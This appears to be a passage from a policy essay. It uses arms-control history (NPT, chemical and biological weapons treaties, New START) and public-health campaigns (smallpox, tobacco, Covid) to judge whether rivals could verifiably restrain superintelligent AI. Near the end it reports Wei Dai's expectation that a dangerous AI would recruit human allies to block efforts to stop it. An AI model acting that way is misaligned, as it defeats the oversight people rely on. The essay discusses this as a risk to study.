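Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, *G* is what the cheat gains by having it, *k* is the cost of the work, *S* is what the two sides together save by having a deal, and *τ* is the chance of catching an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. If secret work has a 10% chance of success per period, the other side must catch a third of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20%, it must catch 87.5% of them. Verification therefore has to be much better when a cheat could succeed quickly.

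Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to monitor compliance. If they aren't, a state has to admit inspectors. An agreement is then possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to satisfy the inspectors' government, but not so much that it would rather exploit the information against the inspected state than keep the deal. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that a cheat could build quickly and use decisively.

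The history of the 1920s and 1930s fits this account well. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them, and naval treaties held back construction until the mid-1930s. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused the inspections that a wider deal would have needed, partly because they would have shown how little it had in its stores, a "bareness of the cupboard" that the minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing.

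In a sadder example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces they wanted to search, and the office that had hidden his weapons also protected him from assassins. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

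The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) shows that negotiators can sometimes agree on inspections despite concerns about secrecy. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. American officials proposed closely monitoring a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

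Coe and Vaynman's theory starts from two states that would both gain from a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* reasonably points out that both sides must be open to a bargain before anyone needs to work out how to enforce it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Vaynman now does too, according to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which says uncertainty from a new leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

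### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. In December a UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

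Governments already feared nuclear weapons when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, less than a year after Hiroshima, but the plan still failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviets would have had to stop their research and open their territory while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept their know-how even after giving the bombs up. A country that was behind in AI might see a treaty freezing development in much the same way.

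In another of these works, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive. This supports Carlsmith's view that political will can change a great deal, though here it changed back before leaders reached an agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required much less of the superpowers. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they were to receive help with civilian nuclear power, and the five countries that already had the bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting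 the bomb.

Verification was also easier than it would have been under a ban on designing bombs. Coe and Vaynman note that reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce bomb material, while a government could hide weapons design in many military bases. Inspectors could therefore check the material without learning much about a country's army. They still missed a secret programme in Iraq, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers. Responses to cheating have varied. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

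Kennedy's forecast makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) look more successful than it was. He was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, and he had a motive to make the danger vivid. India, Israel and Pakistan all got the bomb without joining the treaty. It also did little to restrain the countries that wrote it. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. The NPT is a better model of how the United States and China might keep dangerous AI systems away from everyone else than of how they might restrain themselves.

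### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. After signing, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

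Negotiators spent several years in the 1990s drafting rules for inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but would expose its biological defence work and drug companies' secrets. This is almost exactly the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Weapons work can look like vaccine research and needs little space, so inspectors would have to see nearly everything a laboratory does.

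The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a permanent staff of inspectors. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This was one of the largest acts of disarmament in history, but it covered only what governments had declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. International investigators later blamed its government for another sarin attack, which killed more than 80 people in 2017. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire stockpile, and months later Britain accused it of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury.

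The Chemical Weapons Convention has made chemical warfare much rarer without ending it. That is a good result for a weapon whose harm depends largely on how much of it an army has. A treaty on superintelligence with a similar record might fail completely, because a single violation could defeat its purpose.

The chemical treaty offers AI negotiators one encouraging precedent, since private firms with trade secrets can evidently tolerate international inspection. The treaty's inspectors regularly visit ordinary chemical companies, which can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what the inspectors see.

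### Agreements that are decaying

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the limits. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies wanted Russia defeated in Ukraine.

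The treaty's numerical limits seem to have held. In WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, says that American intelligence could detect a violation without inspectors. The United States accused Russia of breaking the verification rules but never of exceeding the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 because the United States and Russia no longer wanted the same agreement. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year. Donald Trump first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), American officials told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was no longer appropriate. They wanted to include China, which experts expect to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared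 with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. China called this unfair. Russia said any wider deal should also cover Britain and France.

When New START expired, reports described a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In August, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

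An agreement between two countries can stop being attractive when a third country catches up. The United States and China could face the same problem if they agreed to limit AI and another country then built large data centres.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF treaty and the treaties on observation flights and conventional forces in Europe as abandoned before Russia suspended its part in New START. NPT members failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022, and New START expired less than three months before the next conference was due to open in April 2026. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The ban had been fairly easy for them to keep while war seemed unlikely, but they had come to fear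 an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

According to a 2026 occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, such failures are normal. It argues that hostile governments won't limit weapons they consider critical to their aims, and that Washington usually ignores cheating to protect the negotiations. The Soviet germ programme supports the claim about cheating. So does the INF treaty, which the United States left in 2019, years after first accusing Russia of breaking it. But the claim about critical weapons is too strong, because the superpowers considered nuclear missiles critical and still eliminated a whole class of them under the INF treaty.

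### What made countries hold back

People often credit treaties with restraint that had other causes. Taiwan and South Korea gave up nuclear weapons programmes largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb. South Africa dismantled six bombs as apartheid was ending and the threats it feared were receding. These causes could not easily restrain a superpower, because no other country protects it and few can put much pressure on it.

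Low military value explains much of the restraint over germs and gas. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after officials advised him that they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Armies had found gas unreliable in the First World War, since the wind could blow it back and troops with masks could often survive it. But Soviet leaders evidently thought germs were worth having, so countries can disagree about a weapon's value. Hardly anyone thinks advanced AI has little military value.

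Deterrence probably did more than any treaty to prevent nuclear war, and luck also mattered. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and an officer named Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of it.

The details of arms control show reasoned cooperation most clearly. American and Soviet diplomats drafted the NPT together during the Cold War, and engineers on both sides worked out how to check missiles without revealing their designs. The world's nuclear stockpile has since fallen by more than 80% from its peak. Most of that reduction came after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and the Cold War ended, so these political changes made the cuts possible, while verification helped governments carry them out.

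The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles only in 1972, when each could already destroy the other and had little to gain from more missiles. AI rivals might have to stop much earlier, while each still expects the next system to be more useful than the last. The nuclear record is therefore fairly good evidence that rivals *can* restrain themselves if they have reliable verification, but little evidence that they will do so in time.

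### Which cases people count

People who cite history for or against an AI agreement can easily choose cases that suit them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI. Its summary names the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an arrangement on export controls as models, but not the Biological Weapons Convention, which failed in the way critics of an AI treaty fear.

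Survival also biases the record. If 100 worlds invented nuclear weapons and half destroyed themselves within 80 years, historians in the other 50 would all record 80 years without a fatal war. They could not tell from that alone whether their leaders had been wise or lucky. But most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, which weakens this bias. The fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is therefore evidence that the danger was manageable. People could not learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

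Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, thinks the larger error is to underestimate how often countries hold back from building dangerous technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. He estimates that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Edward Teller, who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built.

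Maas also thinks that countries have shown more restraint over weapons than people at the time expected. He finds a few cases in which fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have made a real difference. When a state abandons a weapon, he adds, people tend to conclude afterwards that it would never have worked and that the state would have raced to build it if it had, which is sometimes true.

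Some of Maas's examples are much less useful. One is that inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. He also says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, though weak batteries were surely a large part of the reason. Maas has described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more investigation. *No True Scotland* defends a permissive rule for including evidence from distant and unfamiliar societies.

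Like Grace's list, a list built this way can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works when it is difficult. To measure that, a researcher would have to start with every technology that was feasible, valuable and wanted by rivals, then count how many the rivals gave up. Maas doesn't claim to have done this. He also acknowledges that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. States more often dropped projects that took a long time to produce benefits, earned nothing in the meantime and belonged to a single institution, whereas several companies are developing AI and already sell each version.

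### What inspectors could check

According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that it changes quickly, and that people disagree about its risks in a way they did not about nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would fail if governments copied them for AI.

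Advanced chips are the closest parallel to uranium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds that most proposed treaties would regulate systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The table gives rough judgements of what an inspector would face.

| What a treaty might cover | How hard to check | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|
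| Production of advanced chips | Fairly easy, with few factories | Some manufacturing secrets |
| Large data centres | Fairly easy, since they need buildings and a lot of power | Who uses them, including armies and spies |
| Large training runs | Hard without access or devices in the chips | How the developer trains its systems |
| Copies of finished systems | Very hard, since a copy fits on a few disks | Potentially the whole system |
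| Research on algorithms | Very hard, since a small team can do it | Nearly everything the developer knows |

An AI treaty could work somewhat like the NPT for hardware and somewhat like the Biological Weapons Convention for research. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about hardware. According to Hatz, he argues that governments could make verification no harder than in successful nuclear agreements if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Baker thought states would be less willing to accept expensive checks on AI because they gave its risks a low priority, but he expected this to change if the risks became more pressing.

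Methods for verifying AI agreements might resemble the INF sensor. A device in a data centre could report how much computation the chips had done, or whether a very large number of them were working together, without showing what they were computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips with built-in limits and a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its user. They concede that some of these tools, especially changes to hardware, are not yet ready. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres, and chips, unlike uranium, don't give off radiation.

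Computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would begin regulating at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Tests of finished systems can reveal some dangerous abilities but can't yet show that a system is safe. Because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing power, one proposal would have governments review the limit at least once a year. On Carlsmith's figure, the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, so the same amount of computing could do almost three times as much by the next annual review. Other researchers suggest a review every couple of months, which would keep the increase below 20%, but states have rarely renegotiated an arms limit that often.

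A country could not rely on secrecy to protect its algorithms. In a study that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the American atomic bomb project despite very tight security. He concluded that an AI project shouldn't count on a lead long enough to leave safety work until the end. Leaks would help rivals detect cheating on an agreement, but they would also help anyone who wanted to cheat.

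### When the limited technology is also the profitable one

Commercial value makes restraint more expensive and also harder to verify. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers of the 1930s could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could have checked such a ban without inspections, because nobody would have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but it would have meant giving up cars and lorries. A ban on all large data centres could also be checked without inspections, but it would mean giving up their civilian uses. The more a treaty permits useful AI, the more closely inspectors have to look at what each data centre is doing, and the more secrets they are likely to learn.

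Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study this dilemma for technology in general, where states want to limit military uses without losing civilian ones. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains their theory, inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more secrets when the technology is tightly integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. AI has both problems, so *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But it argues that a narrower limit on superintelligence might work even without ideal verification.

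The narrower limit has the advantage of leaving chatbots, medical tools and most business software alone, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the makers of plastics and fertiliser alone. But the chemical industry gave up almost nothing it wanted to sell, whereas AI companies expect their most advanced systems to be their most valuable products. Work on the permitted systems could also bring companies closer to the forbidden ones, and the temptation to cheat would be larger than with most weapons. A ban on superintelligence is a limit of zero, and Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs more careful monitoring than a limit of 100, because one extra bomb matters more when none are allowed.

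An AI agreement would also have to cover companies. The United States could dismantle its own missiles, but it doesn't own the leading AI systems. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked, and that government lawyers have struggled to match the technology companies' lawyers. A president who agreed on limits with China would have to enforce them against some of the richest companies in the country, which could lobby the next president to withdraw.

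## What public health shows

Countries have cooperated against disease more readily than over weapons, largely because a healthier population in one country rarely threatens its neighbours. Public health is therefore an easier test of the premise than arms control, yet the results have varied widely. The world eradicated smallpox within 13 years of starting a serious effort, but governments took more than 50 years to agree on a tobacco treaty after strong evidence emerged that smoking was harmful. Scientists produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year, but several governments responded to the pandemic too late more than once.

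### Ending smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. Member states agreed the next year but provided very little money until 1966, when they narrowly voted to pay for a serious campaign. At that time, at least 10 million people caught smallpox every year. According to Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran the campaign, the head of the WHO expected it to fail and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would share the blame.

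The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of people in every affected country. In a population without immunity, each patient would infect roughly five others, so outbreaks should die out once slightly more than four in five people are immune. The plan didn't work in crowded parts of India, where the people vaccinators missed often lived close together.

William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, tried something cheaper in December 1966 because he didn't have enough vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios which villages had cases, then vaccinated people there and in the places that infected people were likely to have visited. The outbreak soon ended. Campaigners in other countries developed his idea into a routine known as ring vaccination:

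1. Searchers went from house to house with a picture of the rash, and later offered rewards to anyone who reported a case.
2. A team isolated each patient, sometimes with guards at the door.
3. The team vaccinated the household, the neighbours and anyone else the patient had met.
4. It came back over the next few weeks to look for new cases, and vaccinated another ring of people around any it found.
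5. It also asked where the patient had caught the disease, which often led to an outbreak that nobody had reported.

Teams still had to protect about four in five of the people each patient would otherwise have infected. But they could find most of those people among a few hundred households, so they didn't have to vaccinate tens of millions who might never meet a patient. The method worked because patients rarely infected anyone before they were visibly ill, no animal carried the disease, and vaccination within a few days of exposure usually prevented serious illness.

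In October 1973, health workers in the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar spent about a week searching villages for smallpox and found some 10,000 cases, many times more than local officials had been reporting. India had its last case less than two years later. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a Somali hospital cook named Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in October 1977 and recovered.

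The historian Paul Greenough has described how vaccinators in South Asia sometimes broke into homes and vaccinated people by force near the end of the campaign.

The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid around a third. It saved an estimated $1 billion or more a year, since countries no longer had to vaccinate everyone, treat patients or check travellers. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, and the United States led the work in West and Central Africa. They did this during the Cold War, while remaining enemies. Ken Alibek, who helped run the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme produced smallpox by the tonne, using a strain that Soviet doctors had brought back from India in 1967.

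Smallpox eradication had to succeed in every country, much as a ban on superintelligence would. However, nobody made much money from smallpox, and no government could gain power over its rivals by letting its own citizens catch it. Governments that failed to stop the disease mostly lacked money or skill, so outsiders could help them, whereas a government that wanted to build a forbidden AI system would be trying to make the agreement fail.

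Smallpox was also an unusually good target. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and was supposed to finish by 2000. Cases have fallen by more than 99%, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so searchers can't find outbreaks just by looking for patients. The CIA made the work harder when it organised a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan during its hunt for Osama bin Laden, which gave militants an excuse to treat polio vaccinators as spies and kill them. Vaccinators need the kind of access that intelligence agencies want, and so do arms inspectors.

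### Half a century on tobacco

Smoking usually takes decades to kill someone, which gave cigarette companies a long time to dispute the evidence. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared about 700 London hospital patients who had lung cancer with the same number who had other illnesses, and found that the cancer patients were more likely to be heavy smokers. They then followed about 40,000 British doctors, and by 1956 they had shown that the heaviest smokers were more than 20 times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer.

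The heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm. A few weeks later they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with health authorities and denying that anyone had proved cigarettes cause cancer. For decades afterward, they paid for research that made the question look more open than it was. An executive at one company wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

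People responded anyway, though slowly. The US Surgeon General endorsed the evidence in 1964, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Information accounted for only part of the decline, since governments also raised taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented about 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, while smoking had caused nearly 18 million.

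WHO members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003. More than 180 countries have joined, though the United States signed but never ratified it. The convention commits its members to measures including health warnings and, where their constitutions allow, a ban on advertising. The share of the world's adults who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth in 2024.

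It is unclear how much of this fall the treaty caused. Shannon Gravely and colleagues found in 2017 that smoking fell further in countries that had adopted more of the treaty's main measures, but people in those countries may already have been turning against smoking. Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2019 that world cigarette consumption fell no faster after 2003, because larger falls in rich countries were offset by increases in some poorer ones. China joined the treaty, but its government owns the company that makes nearly half the world's cigarettes, and smoking there has declined slowly. Governments that invest heavily in AI companies, or depend on them for defence, may be similarly reluctant to restrain them.

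Tobacco control never required rivals to trust each other, because a country that taxes cigarettes protects its own people whatever its neighbours do. It still took 53 years to get from the first strong evidence to the treaty, mostly because of addiction and a profitable industry. This is a discouraging precedent for AI restraint, which would have to overcome international rivalry as well.

### Vaccines in a year, but not for everyone

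Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna, an American company, designed a vaccine from it within days, and in December Britain became the first country to approve a Covid vaccine that had been tested in large trials. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Companies moved this fast partly because researchers had already spent years on vaccines for related viruses, and partly because governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

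Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved differ widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated 14.4 million in the first year of vaccination, or 19.8 million when they included deaths that countries had not officially attributed to Covid. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only about 2.5 million up to late 2024, partly because they assumed that the virus killed a much smaller share of the people it infected. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the vaccines, so any estimate depends heavily on such assumptions. Even the lower estimate is a remarkable result for vaccines that did not exist when the pandemic began.

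By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. An international scheme called COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses that year but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had already bought most of the early supply, and India, which was supposed to be COVAX's largest supplier, stopped exporting doses when its own epidemic surged.

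Watson's team estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021. Sam Moore and colleagues modelled a world in which countries shared vaccines according to need, and found 1.3 million fewer deaths by the same date. If rich countries had also kept their restrictions for longer to make up for having fewer doses, the figure would have been 3.8 million.

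| What the researchers estimated | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Averted by vaccines in their first year (Watson) | 14.4 to 19.8 million |
| Averted by vaccines up to late 2024 (Ioannidis) | 2.5 million |
| Avoidable if every country had reached 40% coverage (Watson) | 0.6 million |
| Avoidable if countries had shared by need (Moore) | 1.3 million |
| Avoidable with sharing and longer restrictions in rich countries (Moore) | 3.8 million |

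Compassion seems to have motivated cooperation much more within countries than between them. In the spring of 2020, hundreds of millions of young adults gave up much of their social life to slow a disease that mostly killed old people. Laws and worry about their own health explain some of this, but many also wanted to protect their relatives and neighbours. A year later, rich countries were vaccinating their healthy young people while nurses in poor countries went without.

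### Britain's fear of "behavioural fatigue"

On 9 March 2020, the day Italy announced a national lockdown, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that if the British government acted too early, people would tire of restrictions, making them hard to sustain. Britain did not impose a mandatory lockdown until 23 March. Within days of Whitty's remark, more than 600 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence for "behavioural fatigue". Wood (2020) reported that July in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* that the government's own scientists did not agree that it existed.

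The delay probably did a lot of harm. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. She cited modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. She also thought that earlier voluntary measures might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

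The 23,000 figure matches a model published in 2021 by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College, who estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their range for the 25,600 estimate was about 16,000 to 38,000, so the delay could have caused between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

The public was more willing than officials had feared. When the lockdown began, 93% of people polled by YouGov supported it. Christopher Jarvis and colleagues asked British adults how many people they had met the previous day, and the average was 2.8, compared with 10.8 in a similar survey from before the pandemic. The researchers' later surveys showed similarly few contacts during the third lockdown, which began in January 2021. People were not only obeying the law. According to an analysis reported in The Independent, British infections peaked around 19 to 21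 March, when many venues were closing but before the lockdown.

People complied much less when the rules were hard to follow. Louise Smith and colleagues found that only about 43% of people with Covid symptoms said they had fully isolated. Many could not afford to stop working or had children to look after, so more financial support might have helped more than further persuasion. Trust mattered too. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes Hallett's finding that rule-breaking by ministers and officials significantly increased the risk that the public would stop complying.

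In surveys from 14 countries, Anna Petherick and colleagues found that people did tire somewhat, keeping their distance a little less as 2020 went on, though they wore masks more. But even someone who expected serious fatigue should have been careful about delaying a lockdown. Suppose infections double every three and a half days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. A week's delay then quadruples infections, and people have to stay at home for four more weeks to undo the increase. If people can tolerate only so much lockdown, a government that wants to suppress the virus should start early.

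The reasoning was less foolish if the government did not expect to suppress the virus. According to Hallett's summary, the initial aim was only to slow its spread. Some advisers expected one large wave whatever they did, and thought restrictions would help most near its peak. On that plan, people restricted in early March would have had less patience left in April. By 13 March, however, it was clear that there were several times more cases than advisers had thought and that slowing the spread would not keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

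How much the fear of fatigue affected the timing remains disputed. In a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Whitty's office denied that he had wanted to lock down later than Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and said his advice reflected the central view of SAGE, the main scientific advisory group. The inquiry also found other causes, including that Britain was testing too few people for its scientists to know how widely the virus had spread. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus.

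The epidemiologists Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), both critics of lockdowns, object in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that the inquiry's report treats fatigue as scientific advice that proved wrong, but doesn't address why other advisers let it go unchallenged. That is a fair objection. Research on panic shows that officials have often underestimated the public in emergencies, so the idea of fatigue may have seemed too obvious to need evidence.

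The expectation of fatigue was therefore probably one of several reasons, and nobody can say how many of the 23,000 deaths it caused. But the episode does show how pessimism about collective action can seem correct even when it is wrong. A government that holds back because it expects people to give up never finds out that they would have cooperated.

### A debate about Covid and AI

In the spring of 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that the pandemic was a bad sign for how societies would handle a slow takeoff, in which AI advances gradually. Many of her colleagues hoped that gradual progress would let societies learn from problems with weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. Covid had offered all of these opportunities, she wrote, and most institutions had wasted them. Unless institutions improved, she doubted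 that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

She thought governments had learned too little from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, because the new virus could pass between people without symptoms. Later events partly support her. Hallett called the more infectious Alpha variant of late 2020 "entirely foreseeable", yet all four governments in the United Kingdom failed to act until infections were critical. In a later comment, Krakovna added that Britain had delayed partly to avoid cancelling Christmas. But the same governments did better with the Delta variant in 2021, when they postponed reopening so that more people could be vaccinated.

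Places that had suffered from earlier outbreaks also did much better at the start. Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea changed its laws so that laboratories could begin using new tests quickly. It recorded about 900 Covid deaths in 2020, while Britain, with a population about a third larger, recorded more than 70,000. Societies evidently can learn from a smaller disaster, but they learn much more from their own than from other people's. If an AI system caused a disaster in one country, the others might not change much.

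Krakovna complained that Western countries had at least a month's warning, while the virus spread in China, to buy protective equipment and expand testing, and that most did neither. The inquiry has since said much the same about Britain. She also complained that people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu as late as March, while those who wanted early action came across as panicking. People took far longer to agree on some basic facts. In March 2020 the WHO told the public that Covid was not airborne, and it did not clearly say otherwise for more than a year.

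Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that governments had responded badly but thought AI would be easier in some ways. Most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected to have several years to make the important decisions about AI. He admitted that without an obvious crisis, governments might not switch into the emergency mode that had made them act at all.

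The autumn of 2020 suggests that Shah was too hopeful about what extra time achieves. By then the British government knew what the virus and lockdowns did. In late September SAGE advised ministers to consider a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but England's second lockdown did not begin until 5 November. The second response took more than six weeks, almost as long as the first, because politics rather than ignorance now caused the delay. A few more years would help alignment researchers, but might not help a government unwilling to act on their findings.

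Shah also argued that people could prevent a dangerous AI system from ever existing, whereas pandemic plans mostly limit the damage from a disease that has already appeared. Developers could study failures in weaker systems and fix the causes, which he expected to stay much the same as AI improved. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Their record on prevention since Covid is mediocre. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but the possibility alone is a good reason to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The United States did not order a pause in funding for such work until May 2025, and other countries did not have to follow.

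Shah originally argued that Covid had also been harder because it created many new problems. Raymond Arnold, a programmer who helps run the forum where they were debating, answered with a list of failures to handle familiar problems, such as the American drug regulator slowing the expansion of testing. Shah accepted that this weakened his point.

Shah's most relevant claim for AI policy was that people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. On that basis alone, he put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%. The pandemic barely tested this modest trust, because no company or country wanted to possess Covid. Arnold expected some AI companies to be as careful as New Zealand was with Covid, and others to be unable to do inconvenient things. But New Zealand could keep its people safe by closing its borders while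 other countries failed, and a careful AI company can't protect itself from a careless one this way.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, was more pessimistic than either of them. He expected AI risk to become politicised, and thought a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help block an effective response. He doubted there was an easy remedy for political dysfunction, since so many people had already tried to fix it.
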